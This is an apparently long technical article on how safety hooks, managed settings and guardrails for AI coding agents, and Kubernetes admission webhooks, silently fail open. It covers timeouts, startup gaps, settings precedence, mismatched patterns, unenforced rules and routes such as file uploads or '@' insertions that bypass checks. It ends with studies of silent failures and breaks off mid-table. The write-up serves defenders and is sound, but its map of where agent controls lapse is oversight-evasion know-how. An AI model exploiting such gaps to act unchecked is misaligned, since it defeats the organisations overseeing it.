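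Long inputs miss deadlines even when the checker is idle. If a mail check needs 20 milliseconds per page, a two-second deadline acts as an undocumented 100-page limit, and every longer attachment goes out unchecked. A miss rate of 0.1% may then mean that the check never works on the longest documents.

### Hook timeouts in coding agents

If a hook that runs before a tool call times out, Claude Code normally doesn't block the call. Anthropic explains that Claude Code cancels the hook, discards its output and applies the ordinary permission rules to the call. It warns customers not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate", though the `onFailure` setting can reverse this default. By default, Claude Code does block a change of model if the hook that reviews it times out.

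If a command hook crashes or ends with an error before a tool call, GitHub's Copilot denies the call. But if the hook exceeds its timeout, 30 seconds by default, Copilot shows a warning and lets the call continue to the ordinary permission checks. According to GitHub, this applies even to policy hooks, which administrators install and users can't disable. An administrator who tests a policy hook by making it crash will see the call blocked, and could easily assume that a hook that hangs would block it too.

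| Hook that runs before a tool call | Hook crashes | Hook times out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code command hook, default setting | Call continues, with some exceptions on Windows | Call continues, with some exceptions on Windows |
| Agent SDK callback, default setting | Call continues | Blocked |
| Copilot command hook | Blocked | Call continues |
| Copilot web hook | Call continues | Call continues |

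For Copilot's cloud agent, the ordinary permission checks offer no protection after a timeout, because the agent works without a user present and GitHub grants it all tool permissions in advance. Its firewall also blocks most outside hosts by default, and web hooks fail open on network errors. If a company has the agent send each tool call to the company's own policy server, no call will get a verdict until an administrator allows that server through the firewall.

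A hook's author can work around Copilot's rule by giving the script a shorter deadline of its own. If the script stops waiting for the policy server after 20 seconds and exits with an error, Copilot denies the call. This doesn't help if the machine is so overloaded that the script can't finish within 30 seconds.

### Hooks that wait for a tool server

A Claude Code hook can call a tool on an MCP server, such as one that checks whether an address belongs to a client. If the server is still connecting when the agent tries to act, Claude Code waits up to the hook's timeout. If the server still hasn't connected by then, the action continues without the check. The hook never starts a sign-in, so if the server requires one, the check keeps failing until the user signs in separately.

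When a session launches, Claude Code runs session-start hooks before any MCP server is available to them. It skips the hooks that need one and records this only in the debug log. Those hooks do run if the session-start event occurs again, for example after compaction, so a check placed there can be absent for the first hours of a session and then begin to work. Anthropic recommends a command hook for anything that a session needs at launch.

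### Kubernetes admission webhooks

Kubernetes, which manages clusters of machines, has reversed its default for late checks. Before its API server accepts a change to a cluster, it can send the change to admission webhooks, separate programs that approve or reject it. Each webhook has a deadline of 1 to 30 seconds and a setting called `failurePolicy`. If the webhook returns an error or misses its deadline, "Ignore" lets the change through and "Fail" rejects it, according to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*.

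Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide* lists how the defaults changed between two versions of the programming interface:

| Default | v1beta1 | v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| `failurePolicy` | Ignore | Fail |

Kubernetes 1.16 introduced the v1 interface, and release 1.22 stopped serving the old one. A configuration file that omits both settings has a different effect under each version of the interface.

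Kubernetes' design proposal, *KEP-492* (2019), justified shorter deadlines on the grounds that slow webhooks hurt performance. Its draft of v1 still had Ignore as the default. With the shorter deadline and that default, any change whose check took between 10 and 30 seconds would have started going through unchecked. With Fail, the API server rejects such a change, and the person making it gets an error.

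The new default applies only where nobody has chosen a value. KEDA, a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program a cluster runs, set its webhooks to Ignore in version 2.13, according to KEDA's *Admission Webhooks*. Administrators therefore have to check each webhook's setting. Kubernetes also counts rejections, separating a webhook's real denials from errors and missed deadlines, but it doesn't count a deadline missed under Ignore because the request isn't rejected.

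### Starting before the rules arrive

An agent can begin work while its rules are still on the way. Claude Code downloads the managed settings that a company enters in Anthropic's console, and it usually saves a copy on the machine. Anthropic describes what happens at launch:

| Situation at launch | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| No saved copy, and the developer signs in at startup | Waits up to five seconds for the settings, then opens the session while the download continues |
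| No saved copy, any other launch | Opens the session while the download continues |
| No saved copy, and the download fails | Continues without the console's settings |
| Saved copy | Applies most of it immediately and downloads a new one in the background |
| Saved copy, and the download fails | Continues with the saved settings |
| `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` is on | Waits for a fresh download and exits if it fails |

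For some Team and Enterprise logins, Anthropic can also require the settings before any session starts, whatever the other rows say.

Anthropic describes the period before the settings load as brief. It may often be harmless, since a model can take several seconds to produce its first tool call. A failed download is more serious because the session continues without the console's rules, although rules in a managed file on the machine still apply. Claude Code warns about a failed download in interactive sessions and in the desktop app's Code tab. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added another notice to the Code tab for settings that haven't loaded yet.

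Scheduled jobs get the least protection. A job that runs in a new container each time has no saved copy, so every launch works like the first. The five-second wait doesn't apply because nobody signs in at startup, and nobody is there to read a warning. If the download fails, the whole job can run without the mail rule.

Turning on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` closes this gap, but if a company sets it only in the console, it can't affect a machine's first launch because the machine hasn't downloaded it yet. After one successful download, the saved copy keeps the setting in force. To cover the first launch too, the company has to put the setting in a managed file or a device-management profile on the machine. Even then, a session that never downloads the console's settings starts without waiting.

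The drawback of this setting is that nobody can start Claude Code while Anthropic's server is unreachable. Anthropic exempts the sign-in commands so that a user whose login has expired can sign in again. The setting applies only at startup. If a later hourly check for new settings fails, the session by default continues with the rules it already has.

When Claude Code starts from a saved copy of its settings, it waits up to 30 seconds for the settings server to confirm that copy before connecting any MCP servers the company supplies through the console. If confirmation fails, the session starts without those MCP servers. A mail hook that calls a tool on one of them would then let every email through, even though the hook loaded correctly from the saved copy.

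Kubernetes has the same gap. Administrators normally create its policies through the API server, so the server has to be running before the policies can exist. The gap can be significant when an administrator restores a cluster from a backup (Kubernetes, 2026). Version 1.36 introduced an experimental alternative, in which the API server reads policies from files on disk before it accepts requests. If a file is invalid at startup, the server doesn't start. If someone saves an invalid file later, the server logs an error and keeps the last valid version.

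This feature is off by default. Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* explains that policies on disk can't refer to anything stored in the cluster, because the cluster's database may not be available yet. The server also ignores files that don't end in ".yaml", ".yml" or ".json", so the strict startup check won't catch a policy saved with a stray ".txt" at the end. Claude Code similarly ignores a managed settings file with the wrong ending.

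### Retries and circuit breakers

An executor can retry a check that misses its deadline. If misses are independent and occur 0.1% of the time, one retry reduces them to one in a million, or ten a day instead of 10,000. But a long attachment that timed out once will time out again, and retries make an overloaded checker slower. In the queueing example, 14% of checks miss their deadline when nine arrive per second. Retrying each of those once adds about 1.2 checks per second, and the checker can't handle the resulting 10.2. The queue then keeps growing until nearly every check is late. This assumes that the checker keeps working on requests the executor has abandoned, so cancelling them helps. A short random pause before each retry also helps.

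Retries are most useful for brief faults in starting a check. According to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, an action proceeds by default when a hook fails, but users can set the hook to block the action instead. *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, describes a problem for a user who had chosen blocking. When the user moved a running agent between windows, Cursor couldn't start the hook, and the agent often couldn't run any shell commands until the user reloaded the window. The user asked Cursor to retry, or to report a recoverable error, instead of treating its own fault as a denial. A retry would have kept the protection and removed a reason to turn it off.

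Engineers often protect an overloaded service with a circuit breaker, which stops sending it requests after several failures in a row and tries again after a pause. The pause gives the service time to recover and saves callers from waiting. But if the executor fails open, every call made during the pause runs unchecked. At ten million calls a day, a 30-second pause leaves nearly 3,500 calls unchecked, including many that the checker could have handled. A breaker that stops the agent is safer, and Claude Code's auto mode does this after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

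### Verdicts that arrive after the action

Some checks run asynchronously, so the action doesn't wait for them. Claude Code offers this for command hooks, and it suits logging or a slow test of code that the agent can still correct. An asynchronous hook can't stop an email from being sent, and `onFailure` has no effect on it.

A hook can also become asynchronous by accident. Suppose a developer speeds up a slow mail hook by moving the policy check into a background process. The main script now exits at once, and Claude Code stops reading its output shortly afterwards. Any denial the background process prints after that has no effect. The developer may see the denial in the script's log and conclude that the hook works. Anthropic advises printing the decision first and starting any background work afterwards.

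### What a longer deadline costs

Extending the deadline works well for reducing missed checks during short bursts. In the queueing model, with nine checks arriving per second, raising the deadline from two seconds to ten cuts misses from 14% to 0.005%. Only the slow checks take longer, so most users would notice little difference.

If the checker can't keep up, a longer deadline only delays the lapse. When 11 checks arrive per second and the checker can handle 10, the wait grows by about a tenth of a second every second. Checks start to miss a two-second deadline after 20 seconds, and a 30-second deadline after five minutes. For the mail check that needs 20 milliseconds per page, a 30-second deadline raises the hidden limit from 100 pages to 1,500, which may be enough in practice.

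If the checker hangs completely, the agent waits out the full deadline on every call. Over 200 consecutive calls, a 30-second deadline adds 100 minutes of waiting, while a two-second deadline adds less than seven. In a fail-open system, each action still runs unchecked after the wait. Kubernetes encourages short deadlines for webhooks because each webhook adds to the time a request takes.

Deadlines also nest. If a hook has 30 seconds and the policy server it calls has 60, raising the server's limit has no effect, because the hook times out first. The innermost deadline should be the shortest, so that the hook still has time to return a denial.

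Making the check faster avoids these trade-offs. Simple rules, such as a list of permitted domains, can run inside the executor, leaving only the doubtful cases for a slow model to judge. For email, the mail system can also hold each message in an outbox until a verdict arrives, while the agent moves on to other work. The check could then take ten minutes without slowing the agent, but the outbox would still need a default for messages that never get a verdict.

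## When the rules in force differ from the rules that were written

A checker that answers on time may still be applying the wrong rules. Configuration drift is a growing difference between the settings an organisation intends and the settings actually in force. It takes four forms, illustrated here with the rule against emailing outside the company:

| Kind of drift | What happens to the mail rule |
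|---|---|
| Staleness | An administrator adds the rule on Monday, but a session that has been open since Friday doesn't have it yet |
| Precedence | The rule reaches the machine, but another source of settings displaces it |
| Mismatch | The software loads the rule, but its pattern doesn't match the mail tool |
| Coverage | The rule works in one product and never reaches another |

Restarting the agent often cures staleness but does nothing for the other three.

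### Staleness

Open Claude Code sessions check for new console settings every hour. If the sessions check at different times, a new rule takes half an hour on average to reach each one. With 400 sessions open, each sending two emails an hour, about 400 emails would go out from sessions that didn't have the rule yet.

Some changes take longer to apply. Hooks run shell commands, so Anthropic requires the user of an interactive session to approve a new or changed hook from the console. A stricter mail hook doesn't apply to that session until the user accepts it. Changes to a few settings, such as the default model, take effect only at the next launch.

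Anthropic also warns that a session left open for weeks can lag behind a rollout. A company can set a minimum version of Claude Code, but the program checks it only at startup. For example, `onFailure: "block"` needs version 2.1.295, so a session that started on an older version can't use it until the user restarts the session, even if the company has since made 2.1.295 the minimum.

Resuming an old conversation can give the model outdated information. A hook can add text to the model's context, such as a list of the company's current clients. When a user resumes the conversation, Claude Code replays the saved text for earlier turns instead of running those hooks again, so the list may include a client who left last month. A list that changes is better placed in a session-start hook, which does run again.

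Instruction files such as AGENTS.md can go unedited while a project's code keeps changing. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were first saved. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 files that had never changed among 100 popular open-source projects. All 24 projects were active, and two had recorded more than 1,500 changes to their code since adding the file.

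References to things that no longer exist are better evidence of staleness than a file's age, because an old file may still be correct. According to another study cited in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, an automatic checker found references to missing code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 public repositories. For 24 days, a file in OpenAI's Codex repository contained an instruction for agents to update a deleted document. That probably did little harm, but in another case agents followed a stale rule to store amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents.

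Correcting one copy of a rule may leave another out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes a project whose instructions for adding an agent still point to a folder's old location, although a second instruction file in the project already gives the new one.

### Precedence

Claude Code can receive managed settings from four sources. From highest to lowest priority, they are:

1. Remote settings, from Anthropic's console or a company's own gateway.
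2. Policies that the IT department delivers through the operating system.
3. Managed settings files on the machine.
4. On Windows, a registry entry that the user can edit.

The default, in which the highest-ranked source with any policy settings displaces most of what the others contain, is called "first-wins". A company could lose its mail rule like this:

1. In January, the IT department puts a managed settings file on every laptop. Its deny list blocks the tool that sends mail and stops agents from reading the contracts folder. There is no other source, so both bans apply.
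2. In March, an administrator saves one setting in the console, which deletes old transcripts after 14 days.
3. Running sessions download the new setting within about an hour. The console outranks the file, so the transcript setting is now almost the whole policy.
4. Neither ban applies any more, and Claude Code shows no warning.

Deleting the console setting doesn't restore the bans immediately, because each machine keeps its saved copy until the next successful download.

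Some restrictions, such as the list of blocked MCP servers, survive because Claude Code reads them from every source that administrators control. If the IT department had blocked the whole mail server instead of denying the tool that sends mail, the ban would have survived the March change. Administrators can't tell this from reading the two rules, so they have to know which settings are exceptions.

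Adding one restriction can remove several others. Claude's desktop app can pass coding sessions its own policies, such as a list of permitted network addresses and limits on file access. By default, Claude Code ignores those policies if an administrator has delivered any managed settings to the machine. Anthropic gives the example of a setting that turns off local coding sessions in the desktop app. If an administrator deploys it to a machine that had no managed settings before, the desktop app's policies stop applying.

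The alternative to "first-wins" is "merge", which applies all the sources that administrators control. If two sources give different values for the same setting, the higher-ranked source usually prevails, but lists combine and locks take their strictest value. In the example, merging would restore both bans. An administrator has to turn on merging in the highest-ranked source, because a lower source can't enable it.

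Merging is risky because it combines lists of permissions as well as bans. Suppose the January file also let agents run any Python program without asking. Claude Code would have ignored that permission since March, and merging would revive it along with the bans. Anthropic therefore advises companies to merge only if administrators control every lower-ranked source. It would also be sensible to read all the old files first, since an administrator may have written a permission years ago for a reason nobody remembers.

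A design in which restrictions can only accumulate avoids much of this problem. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes such a design for its coding agent, Cortex Code. A user can load a profile that adds rules, but the profile can't permit anything that the company's file denies. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a similar design for agent software generally, in which deny rules take effect before any hook, automatic checker or approval request. It lists an old "always allow" overriding a newer deny as one possible failure. If users chose "always allow" for a mail tool in spring and the company banned it in autumn, the ban would fail for the people who already use the tool. The proposed order is hard to achieve in practice, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* reports that its own software doesn't fully follow it.

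Instructions within a single text file have no ranking. A language model flagged contradictions in 28 of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues examined, and a researcher confirmed 16 of them. One project told agents to put new components in two different folders. The researchers quote Anthropic's documentation, which warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules. If a long file bans outside email and a later line asks for a weekly report to a client, the agent might obey the ban one week and break it the next.

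### Rules that match nothing

A missing wildcard is one reason a hook can load correctly and never run. Another is a change in a tool's name. Claude Code names each MCP tool after its server, but if the server comes in a plugin (a package of add-ons), the name also includes the plugin. Suppose a company first sets up a server called "mail" directly and later distributes it in a plugin called "office":

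| Hook pattern | Server set up directly | Server in the plugin |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__mail` | Matches no tool | Matches no tool |
| `mcp__mail__.*` | Matches every mail tool | Matches no tool |
| `mcp__plugin_office_mail__.*` | Matches no tool | Matches every mail tool |

A hook that worked for months stops running on the day of the move, although nobody has edited the policy. The pattern `mail__.*` would work in both cases, because patterns with wildcards can match any part of a name. It would also match the tools of a server called "voicemail", but for a safety rule, matching too many tools is better than matching too few.

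File paths cause similar problems. On Windows, Claude Code gives hooks paths with backslashes, so a hook meant to block files whose path contains `/contracts/` never matches, and the agent can read the contracts. The same hook works on a Mac. A pattern can also be too narrow. According to Anthropic, a hook condition such as `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder in the working directory and misses folders with that name elsewhere in the project.

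Sometimes the software ignores a field. If a developer adds a pattern to a hook event that doesn't support one, Claude Code ignores the pattern without a warning, and the hook runs every time the event occurs. People may notice that, but a misplaced restriction is harder to spot. Claude Code reads a company's required minimum version only from managed settings, so setting it in a project's own settings file has no effect, and Anthropic states that there is no warning.

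A rule about a tool also doesn't cover other ways of getting the same result. If a user types "@" and a file name in a prompt, Claude Code inserts the file's contents without a tool call, so a hook on the Read tool doesn't run. A deny rule for reading that file does block the insertion. Similarly, a hook on the tool that runs skills doesn't run when the user types the skill's name as a command, for which Anthropic provides a separate event. A company that wants to keep contracts away from the model therefore needs a deny rule for the files as well as a hook on the Read tool.

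People can misread patterns too. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) found that they had done so in *Scanning the Harness*. They built a scanner for agents' configuration files and ran it on 3,171 public repositories. It flagged broad permissions for `find`, a file-search command that can also run other programs, as permission to run anything. But Claude Code doesn't automatically approve the forms of `find` that run programs or delete files. A separate audit script repeated the mistake, and correcting it removed 62 findings. This error made the permissions look more dangerous than they were. An equally plausible misreading would make a missing restriction look present, and a second check based on the same misunderstanding wouldn't reveal it.

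### Products and routes that a rule never reaches

Where a rule applies can depend on how an administrator delivers it and where the agent runs. Anthropic documents several combinations:

| Type of session | Console settings | Managed file on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | Apply | Applies unless a higher source displaces it |
| Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud | Apply | Doesn't apply |
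| Claude Tag in Anthropic's cloud | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Cowork on the user's machine | Don't apply | Applies unless a higher source displaces it |
| Cowork in a full virtual machine | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Cowork on Anthropic's remote machines | Don't apply | Doesn't apply |

Claude Tag, a product whose sessions have tools for the messaging service Slack, has its own admin settings. In three of the six rows, neither of the two usual ways of delivering a Claude Code policy works. The virtual machine is especially easy to miss. A company might require it to isolate Cowork from the rest of the computer, but the managed file isn't present inside it, so the mail rule doesn't apply there.

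Whether a policy applies can depend on the credential an agent uses as well as the product. A company may have one organisation in Anthropic's Claude service for its staff and another in the Claude Console, where developers create API keys for their programs. Settings for the staff organisation don't reach an automated job that signs in with a Console key. Claude Code also doesn't download the settings if it gets its key from a helper script. Anthropic suggests putting a managed settings file on the machine that runs the job, or giving the job a token from the staff organisation. A company that tests its policy on employees' laptops would miss the gap, because the laptops use staff logins.

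The command-line and desktop versions of Snowflake's Cortex Code read the same rules file. Rules written as `account(...)` can limit which customer accounts the agent connects to. The command-line version enforces these rules, but the desktop version reads them without enforcing them. A separate setting for permitted accounts works in both.

Guardrails in AISIX, a gateway from API7, can block requests that contain forbidden text, but according to *Guardrail Behavior*, they don't check file uploads or downloads. If a guardrail blocks messages that contain a client's name, an agent can still upload a spreadsheet with that name in it. The gateway records the upload with empty guardrail fields, but nothing in the record shows that a check was missed. Setting the guardrail to fail closed doesn't help, because the gateway never tries to run it on the file.

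Routine maintenance can open other gaps in AISIX. Administrators attach each guardrail to something, such as a model, a team or the whole environment, and three ordinary changes can leave requests uncovered:

- **Deleting a model.** This also deletes any guardrail attachment to that model. If it was the guardrail's only attachment, the guardrail remains in the system but checks nothing. The dashboard labels it "Not attached", and the gateway logs one warning.
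- **Putting a model in a group.** If a program sends its request to the group, guardrails attached to the individual model don't run, even when that model answers.
- **Adding a more specific name.** A guardrail attached to `openai/*` covers requests for `openai/gpt-4o` until somebody adds a separate entry with exactly that name.

Attaching the guardrail to the whole environment avoids all three, though it still doesn't cover files.

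An upgrade can also change what an unchanged guardrail does. Older versions of AISIX ignored the `fail_open` setting on guardrails that search for keywords or personal data. If someone had set it to "true", it takes effect after the upgrade, and the guardrail starts letting through content that the gateway can't read. *Guardrail Behavior* advises administrators to review those settings before upgrading. AISIX also used to check some of the reasoning that models write before an answer, and it no longer does so deliberately. A forbidden phrase that appears only in that reasoning could once block a response but now usually won't.

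### What to do with an invalid entry

A typing error forces the software to decide how much of a policy to keep. Claude Code and Cortex Code use four approaches between them:

| Treatment | Where it happens | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the entry | Claude Code, for one malformed permission rule | The missing rule may have been a ban |
| Drop the file | Claude Code, for a user's or project's settings file with broken JSON | Every rule in the file disappears |
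| Use a stricter value | Claude Code, for many unreadable locks; Cortex Code, for an invalid policy file | Permitted work stops |
| Refuse to start | Claude Code, for a managed file with broken JSON | Nobody can work until someone fixes the file |

Dropping an entry disrupts work the least, but if the entry is a ban, the agent is left with more freedom than the company intended. When Claude Code can't read a managed list of denied actions at all, it partly compensates by also suspending the accompanying list of permitted actions, so that the permissions don't apply without their restrictions. If only one rule in the deny list is malformed, Claude Code skips that rule, warns about it and keeps the permissions, so a typing error in the mail rule can allow outside email. It is stricter with blocked network domains, where a single invalid entry suspends the list of permitted domains and can cut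 off the agent's access to those sites.

The strictest value isn't always obvious. Turning on `disableAllHooks`, which looks like a restriction, would also unload the company's own policy hooks, so Claude Code drops an invalid value for that setting. It also ignores an invalid version limit, which Anthropic describes as failing open by design. The desktop app handles some mistakes differently from the command-line program. For many managed settings, Claude Code accepts "true" in quotation marks as true, but in the setting that blocks external browsing, the desktop app ignores the quoted word and only logs a warning.

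If Cortex Code's policy file contains invalid JSON or an invalid setting, the command-line version switches to a restrictive configuration and displays "Enforcement config error - restricted mode". Users see the problem immediately and have a reason to report it. But if the file is missing or its name is mistyped, the agent runs with each user's own settings instead of the policy.

Claude Code's refusal to start has similar exceptions. If a managed file contains broken JSON, no session starts, even if another source has a valid policy. But an empty file counts as valid. And if the operating system denies access to a file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, sessions start without that file's policy. This could happen if the IT department accidentally made the file readable only by the administrator account. An administrator who opened the file would see nothing wrong, because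 it would be in the right place with the right contents.

Programs that generate policies can also fail either with an error or silently. A company can have Claude Code run a helper program that works out the settings for each machine. If the helper crashes at startup, Claude Code won't start. But if the helper prints the settings without the outer `managedSettings` label, Claude Code applies none of them and reports no error.

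The console's editor can catch some mistakes before they spread by checking settings against a published list of valid names and values, but an administrator can still save after a warning by clicking "Update with errors". Blocking the save could reject valid settings, because the list can lag behind new releases. If every setting is invalid and none has a stricter fallback, Claude Code normally keeps its previous saved copy. This is Cloudflare's "fail stale" approach, and it works only on machines that have already downloaded a valid policy.

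Even a valid policy file can be ambiguous. In Cortex Code, a company lists an agent's permitted tools under `onlyAllow`, and `defaultMode` determines what happens when no rule matches. According to one part of Snowflake's documentation, tools outside the list remain available if `defaultMode` is "allow", which is the default. According to another, the list blocks them before `defaultMode` applies. A company that lists five tools and leaves `defaultMode` unchanged could therefore be limiting the agent to those five or barely restricting it. Setting `defaultMode` to "deny" blocks unlisted tools under either reading.

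### Errors that stay hidden until someone needs the setting

Many of these errors have no effect until the agent attempts a particular action. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, called such mistakes latent configuration errors. They studied settings that control how widely used software handles failures. A program doesn't need these settings to start, so it often doesn't check them until something has gone wrong. Depending on the program, 14.0% to 93.2% of these settings had no dedicated check at startup.

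The researchers' tool, PCheck, finds the code that will later use a setting and runs a safe imitation of it at startup. For example, it could check that a backup folder exists before the first backup is due. PCheck detected more than 75% of the real latent errors they tested. The study predates today's AI agents, but a mail hook has the same weakness. If the path to its script is wrong, nothing fails until the agent first tries to send an email.

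Kapner and colleagues found possible latent errors in agents' configuration files. Claude Code skips a custom subagent if its file has no description. Of the 773 setups with subagents, 22 (2.8%) had at least one such file. If the missing subagent was meant to review outgoing messages, the main agent would work without that review. They also found 23 repositories whose instruction files import a missing file, and after review they kept 11 of these as probable defects. The study examined files without running the agents, so it doesn't show how often these mistakes changed what an agent did.

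Checking every reference at startup would produce many false alarms. One of the scanner's rules flagged broken references in 33.1% of the setups. In a sample of 112 alerts from setups and skill collections, an automatic classification found 49 dead paths and 21 wrong paths, but the other 42 alerts pointed to files that the agent was supposed to create later. A startup check for hooks could compare each pattern with the names of the available tools and report any pattern that matches none. That would catch the mail server's move into a plugin, but it would also raise a false alarm for a correct hook whose server hadn't connected yet.

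## How often software fails without an error: the studies

Nobody appears to have published how often AI agents' rules stop applying in ordinary use. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of agents and from older research on distributed systems, such as databases and file systems that run on many machines. Many distributed systems have public bug trackers, where users report failures and developers discuss the causes, so researchers can sample the reports and work out what went wrong.

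### Errors that programs detect and then mishandle

For *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues randomly sampled 198 severe failures that users had reported in five systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase and the file system HDFS. They studied the code, logs and discussion for each failure and reproduced 73 of them. In 48 of the 198 failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

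In 44 of those 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the software had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. Among the less serious failures, the share was only 25%. The programmers had nearly always expected that an error could occur, but the code that was supposed to deal with it was faulty:

| What was wrong with the error-handling code | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
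| It shut down the whole system over a minor error | 8% |
| It contained an unfinished "to do" note | 2% |
| It had another mistake that running the code once would expose | 23% |
| It had a more complex mistake | 34% |

HBase, for example, splits a table region that grows too large. In one case, HBase removed the old region's record, and then the split failed. The error handler only logged "split failed", so the data was lost. The developers fixed this by making the handler retry.

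Gemini CLI's policy enforcer has a similar flaw that turns an error into an approval. The 92% figure shows how much damage careless error handling can do, but it doesn't measure how often such handling causes lapses, which would rarely appear in a sample of user complaints.

Of the 198 failures, 76% produced an explicit error message. That message could be hard to find, because even a minimal reproduction of the failure printed a median of 824 log messages.

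Yuan and colleagues also wrote Aspirator, a program that searches code for the three simplest mistakes in the table. In nine systems it found 121 bugs and 379 examples of bad practice, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems the researchers reported. In one case, an error handler contained only a comment that the error would "never happen". The error could happen if a number grew too large, and ignoring it could have lost data. Aspirator's own code also had five empty error handlers.

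Commercial services have similar problems. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues examined hundreds of severe incidents at Microsoft Azure and found that faulty error handling accounted for 31% of the bugs. Of those, 29% involved a hung component that the fault detectors missed, and 17% involved silent data corruption that no code checked for, so this kind of corruption made up about 5% of all the bugs.

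Timeout bugs are often harder to diagnose. According to He, Dai and Gu (2018), 60% of timeout bugs in server software produced no error message, 11% a misleading one and only 29% a correct one. The most common causes were a badly chosen timeout (47%) and a missing one (31%). People could still notice many of these bugs, because 40% made a system unavailable and 33% made a job fail. But a mail check that times out in a fail-open system may cause no visible failure.

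### Failures that monitoring misses

Monitoring can show a service as healthy while its users can't use it. Peng Huang and colleagues described this as "gray failure" at a 2017 workshop. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists their examples, which include lost network packets, memory leaks and slow performance. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that works perfectly for test requests from inside its data centre, while an overloaded firewall has kept users out for an hour. *Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024), a talk about experience at Azure, calls this mismatch "differential observability".

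A mail checker can fail in the same way. Suppose a monitoring program on the checker's own server confirms every minute that the checker is running, but a wrong proxy setting keeps employees' laptops from reaching it. If the laptops fail open, they send emails unchecked while the dashboard still shows the checker as running. Users know that something is wrong in an ordinary gray failure, but these employees have no reason to suspect it.

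In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) collected 100 failures, 20 from each of five systems, in which part of a program stopped working properly but the program kept running. Some function was stuck in 48 cases and very slow in 17. Another 15 were silent failures that involved lost or corrupt data, inconsistencies or wrong results. In 68 cases the program couldn't recover until someone restarted or repaired it. The median diagnosis time was 6 days and 5 hours.

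The researchers also mention an eight-hour outage of Microsoft's Office 365 mail service, caused by an antivirus module that got stuck on a suspicious message. People noticed the problem because the mail service stopped working.

To compare monitoring methods, Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 partial failures in six systems:

| Monitoring method | Failures detected, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Heartbeats (regular signals that a program is running) | 0 |
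| Test requests to the program's internal functions | 3 |
| Errors seen by the program's clients | 7 |
| Memory, disk and other resource use | 9 |
| Logs and performance measurements | 11 |
| All of the above | 14 |
| Watchdogs generated from the program's own code | 20 |

The watchdogs worked best because they repeated the program's own risky operations, such as writing to a disk, in a way that couldn't affect real data. They detected failures in a median of 4.2 seconds and reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%. But they are much less useful against silent errors, because an operation that finishes on time with the wrong result doesn't trigger them. For example, a watchdog could detect that a company's mail checker had frozen, but not that it had loaded last month's rules.

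Partial failures remain common in mature software. In *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems*, Wu, Pan and Huang (2024) injected faults into the latest releases of six popular systems and found 20 new bugs that could cause partial failures.

### Promises broken without an error

*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) examines the failures most like silent under-enforcement. In these failures, a system keeps running but does not behave as promised, and there is no crash, timeout or error message. Of 747 genuine failures found in a sample of bug reports from nine systems, 268 (36%) were silent. The share ranged from 20% for MongoDB to 57% for Elasticsearch, and the average across the systems was 39%.

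The researchers then examined 109 of the silent failures in detail. In 87% of them, the documentation or settings explicitly specified the behavior that the software violated. In 10%, the system did not follow its own configuration. For instance, HDFS masked inherited file permissions even when an administrator had turned them on. This is a direct precedent for an agent policy that is correct and present on the machine but has no effect.

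In 73% of the cases, the developers already had a test for the promise that the system broke, but the test covered only certain inputs, settings or timings. Of the broken promises, 68% dated from the system's first stable release, so years of use hadn't prevented these failures.

ZooKeeper, which helps programs on different machines coordinate, is supposed to delete certain temporary records when the program that created them disconnects. Ten years after the first stable release, users were still reporting that it sometimes failed to do so. The researchers describe four of these failures, each with a different cause, and fixing one cause did not fix the others. The causes were two overlapping operations, steps in the wrong order, a faulty error handler and an unexpected change to a server's clock.

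In 40% of the failures, the system met a guarantee at first and violated it later. HDFS is supposed to spread copies of a file across different racks of machines, so that losing one rack doesn't destroy them all. In one case, it did this when it created the file, but after several machines failed, all the copies ended up on one rack. Maintenance, such as an upgrade or the removal of a machine, helped trigger 23% of the failures.

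In 34 cases, users explained how they noticed the problem, and all of them found it indirectly. About two thirds saw something odd in a log, a file or the performance of another task, and the rest got an error from a different request. One user noticed a failure during a data migration and cancelled the migration in time, but admitted to being "quite lucky".

MongoDB may have a low share of silent failures because it leaves many internal checks on in production, and the program crashes when one fails instead of continuing. Some users had crashes after upgrading, but the developers preferred to fix the underlying bugs rather than turn the checks off. This is much like choosing fail-closed for an agent's rules. However, MongoDB differs from the other eight systems in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the checks are the reason for its low share.

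*Deriving Semantic Checkers from Tests to Detect Silent Failures* (Lou, Parikesit and colleagues, 2025) supports the earlier finding about tests. Its tool, T2C, turns existing tests into monitors for systems in production. For example, one ZooKeeper test creates a temporary record called "/stest" and checks that it disappears. T2C converts this into a check that can apply to any temporary record. The tool converted 672 tests from four systems. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent failures, and the monitors detected 15 of them, in a median of 0.188 seconds. Developers had written most of the original tests long before the failures occurred, so they knew what the system should do but had checked it for only a few examples.

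### Why the silent shares differ

The studies give very different figures for failures without an error, partly because they count different things:

| Sample | Share | What counts |
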